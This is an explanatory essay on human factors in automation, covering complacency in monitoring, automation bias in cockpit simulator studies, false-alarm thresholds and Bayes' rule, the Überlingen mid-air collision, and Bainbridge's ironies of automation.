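If catching a failure earns 20 points, the best policy with the 87.5 percent monitor is never to look, because each look takes away one point and earns back only two-thirds of a point on average. An operator who follows this policy will detect no failures and will still be doing the job as well as possible. If a catch earns 100 points, looking is worthwhile with either of the laboratory monitors. With the monitor that misses one fault in 100 hours, a catch would have to earn 36,000 points before looking was worthwhile.

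The 1993 experiment is open to this criticism. Its participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, and nobody told them how much a missed fault would count against them. But the results are hard to explain as good management of attention. People who neglected the gauges should have had more time for tracking and fuel, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task in their 1992 report. An efficient operator should also check the gauges more often when the monitor is worse, as the example shows for a catch worth 20 points, but the people with the 56 percent monitor apparently did not.

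*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for. Its model assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a simulation of this kind. The best pattern of checking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as in the table when a catch is worth 100 points. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. So at least some of the misses look like real complacency, by a standard that does not depend on whether the person caught the fault.

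It may not matter much to a cockpit designer which side is right. An operator who has good reasons to check the automation rarely will miss the same failures as one who rarely checks it out of habit. If safety depends on the operator catching a fault within ten seconds, the design is bad in both cases.

### A cause or just a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in 2004. They called complacency a folk model, a popular label that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. People say the crew missed the failure because they were complacent, but their evidence for the complacency is that the crew missed the failure. A good explanation would break the event down into parts that someone could measure, such as where the crew was looking and what else they were doing.

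This is a fair description of how accident reports have often used the word. The definition in the reporting system's manual encourages this use because it relies on self-satisfaction, which an investigator can't observe after the event. Data from the same system also show that the label can hide different causes. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, summarises a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami, whose crew was busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

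The criticism is weaker against the experiments. Parasuraman's group predicted that people would miss more failures when reliability was constant, and that prediction could have failed, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. The group also measured reaction times, tracking and fuel management, which let them rule out some rival explanations. In this research "complacency" refers to a pattern of detection under stated conditions, so an investigator cannot infer a particular pilot's character from it.

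The experiments did not measure the state of mind in the manual's definition. A person may miss a shifted pointer because she assumes that the monitor has caught everything, or because the fuel pumps have just failed and she is thinking about them. Her score is the same in both cases, although only the first has much to do with trust.

### The weak link to trust

Lee and See suggest that people may miss failures because their trust in automation and their use of it affect each other. This is plausible, but if trust were the main cause, people whose monitor was 56 percent reliable should have trusted it less and detected a larger share of its failures than people whose monitor was 87.5 percent reliable.

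In an experiment by Victor Riley that Gawron describes, students could hand over a simple sorting task to automation. About 35 percent did so under normal conditions and 50 percent when the workload was high, and here too the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a second experiment, a third of the pilots went on using the automation throughout its failure. Riley's participants were choosing whether to use a machine, which is different from watching one, but visible failure apparently did not affect their choice.

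Researchers have also tried to predict who will monitor badly. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a questionnaire for this, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, and tested it on 139 students and then on another 175. It has 20 statements, which people rate on a five-point scale. One is that people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. The questionnaire therefore measures a general attitude to automation, and people can complete it without having seen the engine monitor.

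Two well-known reviews give opposite impressions of the group's comparison between these scores and performance at the gauges. Lee and See write that people with high complacency potential detected 53.4 percent of the constant monitor's failures, against 18.7 percent for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, report that higher complacency potential went with poorer detection.

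The original study, *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993), had 24 participants. Its abstract gives a correlation of −0.42 between complacency potential and detection, but only among people with high scores. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right about the direction of the relationship that the study emphasised. Lee and See instead compare the averages of two groups, which the abstract does not give.

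Both can be true. Suppose that low scorers detect an average of 19 percent of the failures, and that three high scorers, with scores of 70, 80 and 90, detect 70, 55 and 35 percent respectively. Among the high scorers, detection falls as the score rises, but their average of 53 percent is still far above the low scorers' 19 percent.

Both numbers are weak evidence. If half of the 24 people counted as high scorers, a correlation of −0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2. Lee and See's comparison may include as few as six people in each group. Singh and colleagues called the relationship modest.

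A larger study supports Parasuraman and Manzey's reading but raises another doubt about the scale. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave it to 40 students. High scorers did worse at monitoring the automated system, but they also did worse at tracking, which everyone did by hand. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom. The scale may have picked out students who found it hard to concentrate on anything, so an airline that used it to find pilots who trust automation too much could easily reject the wrong people.

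### Taking the gauges back for ten minutes

Warnings and practice do little, so Parasuraman's group tried giving people the monitoring task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same three tasks with an automatic engine monitor. The monitor stayed on throughout for some participants. Others watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle, and they detected substantially more of the monitor's failures after it came back on.

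The researchers tried two ways of deciding when to hand the task back to the person. The model-based version returned it at a time set in advance, and the performance-based version returned it when the person had been monitoring poorly. Both worked. The second doesn't interrupt people who are already monitoring well, but it requires a way to detect what they have missed. The researchers could count missed faults because they had planted them. If an aircraft system could detect every fault the pilot missed, there would be little need for the pilot to monitor.

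Short spells of manual work seem to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and their performance showed no lasting drop when a task returned to manual control. However, they tracked better while one of the other tasks was automated, so a pilot who takes back the job of monitoring the gauges may fly a little less accurately while doing so. It would be sensible to do this during a quiet part of the flight.

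The main uncertainty is whether the remedy would work with real engines. In the simulation, people who watched the gauges for ten minutes had malfunctions to find throughout, which reminded them what a fault looks like and that faults happen. A pilot who watches real engines for ten minutes will probably see no faults, and may become more confident that there is nothing to look for.

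## The false engine-fire warning: why pilots follow wrong advice

In the engine-monitoring experiments, people missed faults that the automatic monitor had failed to report. An aid can also report a fault that doesn't exist, while the other instruments show that nothing is wrong. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of failure with NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of looking at the other available evidence. This habit leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which someone follows an aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

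Omission errors are much like the missed faults that other researchers attribute to complacency. Commission errors are more puzzling, because the aid has just drawn the person's attention to the part of the system where the contrary evidence is.

### The simulated flight

In their best-known experiment, published in 1998 with Susan Heers and Mark Burdick, 25 professional pilots of highly automated aircraft flew a simulator. The route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today, a trade publication. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check for an engine fire on five indicators besides the central alerting display.

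During the flight, this display showed a message reporting an engine fire, while every other instrument showed a healthy engine. All the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that a message on this display was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Sixty-seven percent of them also remembered confirming evidence that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it recurred in a second study of pilots, published in 2001. The pilots used these memories to justify the shutdown. After a real incident, an investigator who relied on such an account would conclude that the crew had checked their instruments.

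The automation also failed in other ways during the flight without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The pilots missed 55 percent of these failures.

The experiment had no comparison group flying without the automation, so it can't show how many pilots would have shut the engine down anyway. An earlier simulator study, by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani in 1992, had one. Its crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. The automated system pointed to one engine, but the traditional instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Seventy-five percent of the crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state followed the wrong advice, compared with 25 percent of the crews with a paper checklist.

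### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on this research for NASA, describes a larger comparison. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid on the same screen that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

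Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six. Students with the aid scored better overall, but on average they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
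|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid did not announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row is the unaided students' total minus the other two rows. That score is perfect almost by definition, because an error on these events meant following the aid's wrong advice, and these students had no aid. They got 18 percent of the ordinary events wrong, so the aid's true advantage may be larger than five points.

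On these figures, the students gained about 0.13 of a correct response on each event that the aid handled correctly and lost about 0.52 on each event where it failed. An aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have lowered their total if they had used it in the same way. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit, eleven extra position reports would not make up for six mishandled engine warnings.

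The students underrated the aid. It announced 94 percent of the events, but they estimated 81 percent. They also expected nearly one directive in five to be wrong, about three times the true rate, and still followed most of the wrong ones. By Lee and See's definitions, they trusted the aid too little but relied on it too much.

Among the 39 aided students, Skitka found that opinions of the aid did correlate with errors. The table shows the correlations, based on the students' answers after the session.

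| Answer after the session | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka's discussion states the reverse, that those who considered the aid most reliable erred least, but the correlations contradict it. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because the students gave their opinions of the aid at the end, when their errors could already have influenced them. Someone who follows a wrong directive without looking at the gauges never finds out that it was wrong, and will remember the aid as more accurate.

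### Effort, authority or shared responsibility

Skitka and Mosier suggested three causes. The first is that people like to save mental effort, and following the aid is easier than checking four gauges. The second is that they treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. The third is that they share responsibility with it and so do less themselves, as people in a group often do when others are working on the same task. Philosophers still make a similar distinction. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account".

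These causes would lead to different behavior once a person has seen the contrary evidence. Someone who defers to the computer's authority would still follow it, but someone who was only saving effort would not, because there is nothing left to look up. Skitka tested this by having 200 other students read scenarios.

In one story, an airliner's crew hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. After checking that the students had understood this, Skitka asked them which engine they would turn off in 18 versions of the story. The versions varied how often the computer was right (50, 80 or 90 percent of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three rates), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed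 the gauges.

The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. Two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. When one source in the airliner scenario was more reliable, most students followed it, whichever it was. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check the other evidence, and that those who have it in front of them don't discount it.

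But the average hides a difference between students, whose individual scores in the airliner scenario clustered around +0.33 and −0.33. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 versions, the gauges were more reliable in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the rest. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly +0.33 by siding with the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges. Some people may therefore give the computer just enough extra authority to settle a tie. That would not explain the results of the experiment with the 80 students, who knew that the gauges were always right.

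This weighs against the authority explanation, at least for students who are told how reliable each source is. Pilots have no reliability percentages to compare, but a 2007 study that Mosier describes suggests that they too take contrary evidence seriously once they find it. When indicators conflicted, the pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and made more wrong diagnoses.

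Saving effort fits these results better, though "laziness" is probably the wrong word. The aided students in the first experiment reported trying as hard as the unaided students, and those who made more errors did not report significantly less effort. The aided students also tracked the target no better and found the session no easier, so they seem to have gained little from any attention they saved by not checking the gauges.

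The scenarios hardly test shared responsibility, because nobody had any monitoring left to share with the computer. The best evidence for it is the 0.66 correlation between commission errors and students' feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility. This is the strongest correlation in the table, but it has the same weakness as the others. Saving effort and sharing responsibility also both lead people not to look, so both explanations could apply.

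The pilots' false memories also raise the possibility that a pilot who has just read "engine fire" might look at a normal gauge and misread it. Mosier describes a similar tendency among experienced pilots to see what they expect rather than what is there. Skitka's scenarios could not have revealed this, because the students were told what the gauges showed and their understanding was checked. If some of the pilots did look and saw a fire that wasn't there, an instruction to look would not have helped them.

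### A preference for doing something

Only the false fire warning gave pilots a reason to act, since the gauges were normal. Pilots who shut the engine down may therefore have been choosing to act, and might have done the same if the gauges had indicated a fire and the computer had not.

The car and power-station scenarios did test both arrangements. For half the students, the computer reported an emergency while the gauges were normal, and for the other half the gauges indicated an emergency while the computer reported none. At the power station, it made almost no difference which source raised the alarm. The students followed the computer in about 68 percent of choices when it recommended shutting down the reactor, and they followed the gauges in about 69 percent when the gauges indicated a shutdown. (These percentages are converted from average scores of 0.36 and −0.38.)

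Risk changed how strong this preference was. Students were more willing to shut down the reactor when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they tended to stop for a reported engine fault in a safe neighbourhood, even when the report came from the less reliable source. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they had no clear preference.

Much of this behavior is sensible. If an unnecessary shutdown does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real fire does 50 (both numbers are invented), shutting the engine down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire is above 2 percent. The pilots in the simulator may have reasoned this way in the moment, although they rejected the idea on the questionnaire. Following the most reliable source is best only when both mistakes do equal harm, so the students' frequent choice of the less reliable source is not necessarily the bias Skitka takes it to be.

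But a preference for action can't explain all commission errors. In the 1992 checklist study, crews had to choose between two engines, so both options were actions, and the aided crews still chose the wrong engine three times as often. Some of the students' wrong directives were also to press one button when the gauges showed that another was correct. Nobody has separated the two influences for the engine fire, because the researchers did not test a version in which the computer reported a healthy engine and the other instruments showed a fire.

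### Accountability, training and a second crew member

The 1998 experiment also tested whether pilots would check the automation more if they had to answer for their decisions. The researchers' attempts to make some of them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who *felt* accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA conference paper, reports the same pattern among students.

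The researchers found this difference among pilots only in a later analysis, and it may reflect the pilots' personalities more than the effect of accountability. A conscientious pilot is likely both to feel responsible and to double-check, and threatening other pilots with a review won't necessarily make them more conscientious. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, students made to answer for their accuracy or overall performance did make fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel accountable, which would leave researchers less room to increase that feeling.

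Airliners have two pilots, who can check each other, but in a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The study used the same simulation as before, with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The copilots helped to watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

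The students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 of the six. The second person evidently added almost nothing. Perhaps the multiplication took up the copilots' attention, or each student relied on the other as well as on the aid. Professional crews were no safer from automation bias in the study with pilots, but no pilots in that study flew alone for comparison.

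Skitka also varied the training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and the second that they must. The third also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but this had no effect.

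None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense if the problem is that people don't look. A directive from the aid can at least prompt them to remember their training and check. When the aid doesn't signal an event, they have no such prompt and would have to watch constantly.

Selecting people by personality does not look promising either. In each scenario study, Skitka compared the students' choices with about ten personality measures and found that one was weakly linked to preferring the computer. That trait was closed-mindedness in the airliner scenario, intolerance of ambiguity in the car and a preference for order in the power station. With so many comparisons, an occasional weak link is likely to appear by chance, and no trait was linked in more than one study.

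### Advice about ice on the wings

If people find it hard to check an aid, designers could try to change the information it gives them. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this in 2001 with a system that warns pilots of ice. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall. Pilots have to push the nose down to recover from a wing stall but pull it up to recover from a tailplane stall, so an aid that gets the ice's location wrong can lead them to make the stall worse.

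Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status* display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command* display that showed how to respond. Both displays improved performance when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays wherever an aid might be wrong, because a pilot who works out the response is more likely to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

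This advice became influential, but it is based on groups of only nine pilots, and the difference between the displays did not replicate when John McGuirl and Sarter returned to the icing task in 2006. A status display can also mislead pilots. If it wrongly shows ice on the tail, a pilot who believes it will choose the wrong response without being told to.

McGuirl and Sarter mainly wanted to know whether pilots would use the aid better if they knew its confidence in each case. They had 30 flight instructors fly 28 approaches each. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. The second group stalled less often, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

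Skitka's students knew only that their aid sometimes failed, so they had no reason to doubt one directive more than another until they checked it. A confidence display can help people adjust their trust from moment to moment by showing when checking is most worthwhile, but only if the displayed confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong. An alerting system that reported a false engine fire with high confidence would give the pilot one more reason to shut the engine down.

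## Collision alarms: false warnings and the decision to ignore them

The pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator received one false fire warning, and all of them acted on it. When an alarm is often false, people may make the opposite mistake and ignore a true warning, which is a form of disuse. Collision alarms are especially prone to false warnings, because most aircraft or cars that come close to each other would have passed safely without one.

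### Setting the threshold

An alarm measures how dangerous a situation looks, and it goes off when the measurement crosses a threshold. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, measures the time left until two aircraft are closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when this time drops below 48 seconds at altitudes above 20,000 feet. At 35 seconds, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend.

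If the designers had chosen 60 seconds instead of 35, pilots would have more time to react, but TCAS would also sound for more aircraft that were about to turn or level off. A 15-second threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but some true ones would come too late. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better sensors can reduce both.

Raja Parasuraman, whose group ran the engine-monitoring experiments, showed with P. A. Hancock how to calculate this trade-off for car collision warnings. Their method appears in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998). The table applies it to a very accurate detector on a road where one event in 1,000 would end in a collision if the driver did nothing.

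| Threshold | Dangers missed | Harmless events that set off the alarm | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Medium | 0.8% | 0.5% | 17% |
| High | 7% | 0.02% | 82% |

With the low threshold, the driver almost always gets a warning when there is danger, but 97 of every 100 alarms are false. The high threshold makes most alarms true, but the system then misses 7 of every 100 dangers.

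### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' formula, which gives the chance that there is really a danger when the alarm sounds:

P(danger | alarm) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all events that are dangerous. H is the hit rate, the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm, and F is the share of harmless events that set it off.

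Suppose that one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the alarm sounds for 99 percent of dangerous events and 5 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 events, 100 are dangerous, and 99 of these set off the alarm. The alarm also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of the 5,094 alarms, 99, or about 2 percent, are true.

A higher hit rate would hardly help. Even if the alarm caught all 100 dangers, only 2 percent of its warnings would still be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise that share to about 17 percent. The same arithmetic applies to other warnings about rare dangers, including the approval requests that software agents send to their users.

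Impending collisions may be even rarer on real roads. Parasuraman and Hancock cite a simulation, based on 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a highway in Albuquerque, that estimated 173 crashes for every million stops by the vehicle in front. At that rate, even if an alarm detected 99.99 percent of dangers and sounded for only 0.01 percent of harmless events, about one in three of its warnings would be false.

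Parasuraman and Hancock thought that more than half of alarms should be true if people are to pay attention to them. But even an alarm that is true 2 percent of the time is informative, since in the example a danger is about 20 times as likely after an alarm as before it. Whether a driver should respond depends on the effort and risk of responding. Looking up at the road takes almost no effort, while braking hard on a busy highway can cause a collision.

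### Reliance and compliance

In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means doing nothing while it is silent. A driver who brakes at a warning is complying, and one who looks down at a map because no warning has sounded is relying on the alarm. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and missed hazards should weaken reliance.

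Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006. Their participants flew a simulated drone with an aid that monitored it for system failures. One version of the aid gave false alarms and another missed failures, and each was right 67 percent of the time. The false alarms mainly harmed how people handled the failures, while the misses mainly harmed their other tasks, presumably because people spent more time checking the gauges themselves.

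Designers usually choose a low threshold because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe tested this choice in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert classified about 75 percent of them correctly. Among 80 aircraft, the simple on-off version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for twelve pilots, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms for another twelve.

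The second group tracked the target better, with an average error of 245 compared with 274, as expected if fewer misses let them rely on the alert's silence. In some conditions they also took about a second longer to respond to conflicts, a mild sign of weaker compliance.

Other results fit Meyer's distinction less well. The second group was far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 against 1.89 on a scale where 0 means guessing. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain this. With the on-off alert, the second group showed both higher compliance and higher reliance, although the additional false alarms should have lowered compliance. About 70 percent of the alerts were still true, so these pilots had no strong reason to ignore them.

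In an experiment published in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses, each 60 percent reliable. The misses affected reliance, as expected, but the false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. People with the false-alarm aid did worse on a separate tracking task than people with no aid. People may never notice a miss, but a false alarm is hard to overlook and may make them doubt the whole system.

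In some tasks, neither missed events nor false alarms change what people do. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, asked 60 students to operate a simulated mine. The students earned 3 minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving drill, and 100 more if they responded when a cart in a hidden window was ready. A tone signaled when to check the cart. Four groups heard equally accurate tones with different thresholds. The strictest tone sounded for 67 percent of the carts that were ready and 3 percent of those that were not, and the most liberal sounded for 91 and 15 percent.

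The students followed about 97 percent of the tones, with little difference between groups. When no tone sounded, they checked the cart about equally often whether the tone missed many carts or few. Zuniga and colleagues think this is because students lost so little by checking. If a check took two seconds (an invented figure), a student would lose 6 minerals, so checking would be worthwhile whenever the tone had more than a 6 percent chance of being true. The tone was true more often than not in every group.

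### How reliable must an aid be?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies to find out when an imperfect aid stops being useful. They took 35 results comparing people's performance with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the benefit to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent reliability, below which people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

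This number is approximate. Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the results, so two equally reliable aids could have quite different effects. In the same year, Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at around 75 percent. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below this level even though they would do better to ignore it.

The estimate is also a poor guide to alarms for rare dangers, because "reliability" here means the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly. The alarm in the Bayes example is 95 percent reliable by this measure, although 98 percent of its warnings are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9 percent reliable. Since a single reliability figure doesn't show how often an alarm misses dangers or how often its warnings are true, a buyer needs to know both rates.

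### Do air traffic controllers ignore their alarms?

Researchers speak of a "cry wolf" effect when false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Air traffic control is a good place to look for it, because controllers' software warns them when two aircraft are about to come too close, and many of these warnings are false.

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. An earlier analysis of almost the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered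 five facilities and reached the same conclusion.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were evidently finding conflicts themselves on their radar screens. Being able to check an alarm seems to greatly affect whether people ignore it. In laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), people ignored many alarms when most were false and they couldn't check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but a heavier workload made them ignore alarms again.

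An unanswered alert is weak evidence of disuse. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of these were very brief. A controller who has already turned one of the aircraft also has nothing left to do when the alert sounds. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates, from how long alerts lasted and when controllers responded, that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances in en-route control.

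Wickens and colleagues concluded that the conflict-alert software needed no substantial change, except perhaps for conflicts that are hard to visualise. In those cases controllers relied on the alert more but complied with it less, which is worrying.

The 2009 study's conclusion may not hold for systems in which hardly any alerts are true, because its controllers could expect about half of theirs to be true. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, warns that controllers may come to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

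### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

According to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the controller was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance, his screen could not show conflict alerts, and he did not know this. A working display would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Without alerts, his screen looked the same as it would have if no aircraft were in conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe did get an alert but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

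The table shows the last 50 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot follows it |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
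| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out twice that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have followed the controller because he had high expectations of air traffic control, had reservations about TCAS, or did not know that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The BFU could not tell which, but it assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

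The crew received two urgent warnings and followed the one from a human. The cry-wolf effect does not explain this decision, because they had seen the other aircraft, took the danger seriously and started to descend within seconds.

The manuals did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup". The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator. The FAA said the Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions.

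Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet. They would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. A pilot in this situation can't decide well just by judging whether the controller or TCAS is more reliable. The result also depends on what the other crew does, so both crews need to follow the same rule.

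A similar case had occurred in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The 747's crew avoided a collision by diving abruptly, which seriously injured nine people.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures from 27 November 2003 to stress that pilots should follow TCAS instructions and not manoeuvre against them. In 2004 the BFU asked for still clearer wording that would require pilots to respond immediately unless doing so endangered the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

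Under such a rule, pilots have to obey some false alarms. This is reasonable for TCAS, since an instruction typically requires an altitude change of only 300 to 500 feet, and a crew with 35 seconds left has no better information. Controllers have a radar screen and often more time, so it makes more sense to let them judge their own alerts.

The rule does not help a controller who doesn't know that TCAS has given an instruction. The controller in Zurich saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to an Airbus on his other screen. The BFU therefore also recommended developing equipment that would send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

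## Air France 447 and the flying skills of airline pilots

Unlike a collision alarm, an autopilot flies the plane itself, and the pilots take over when it can't continue. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people tend to lose the skills they need to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit.

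### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of his work as they can. This usually leaves him to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires physical skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controller may perform like a beginner when he takes over. If the process then behaves oddly, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged an adjustment.

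He also needs to understand the process well enough to deal with a fault he hasn't seen before. People gain this knowledge by controlling a process and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have had that practice.

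Even an operator with all these skills has to know what the process is doing. In manual plants, some operators came to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without this preparation.

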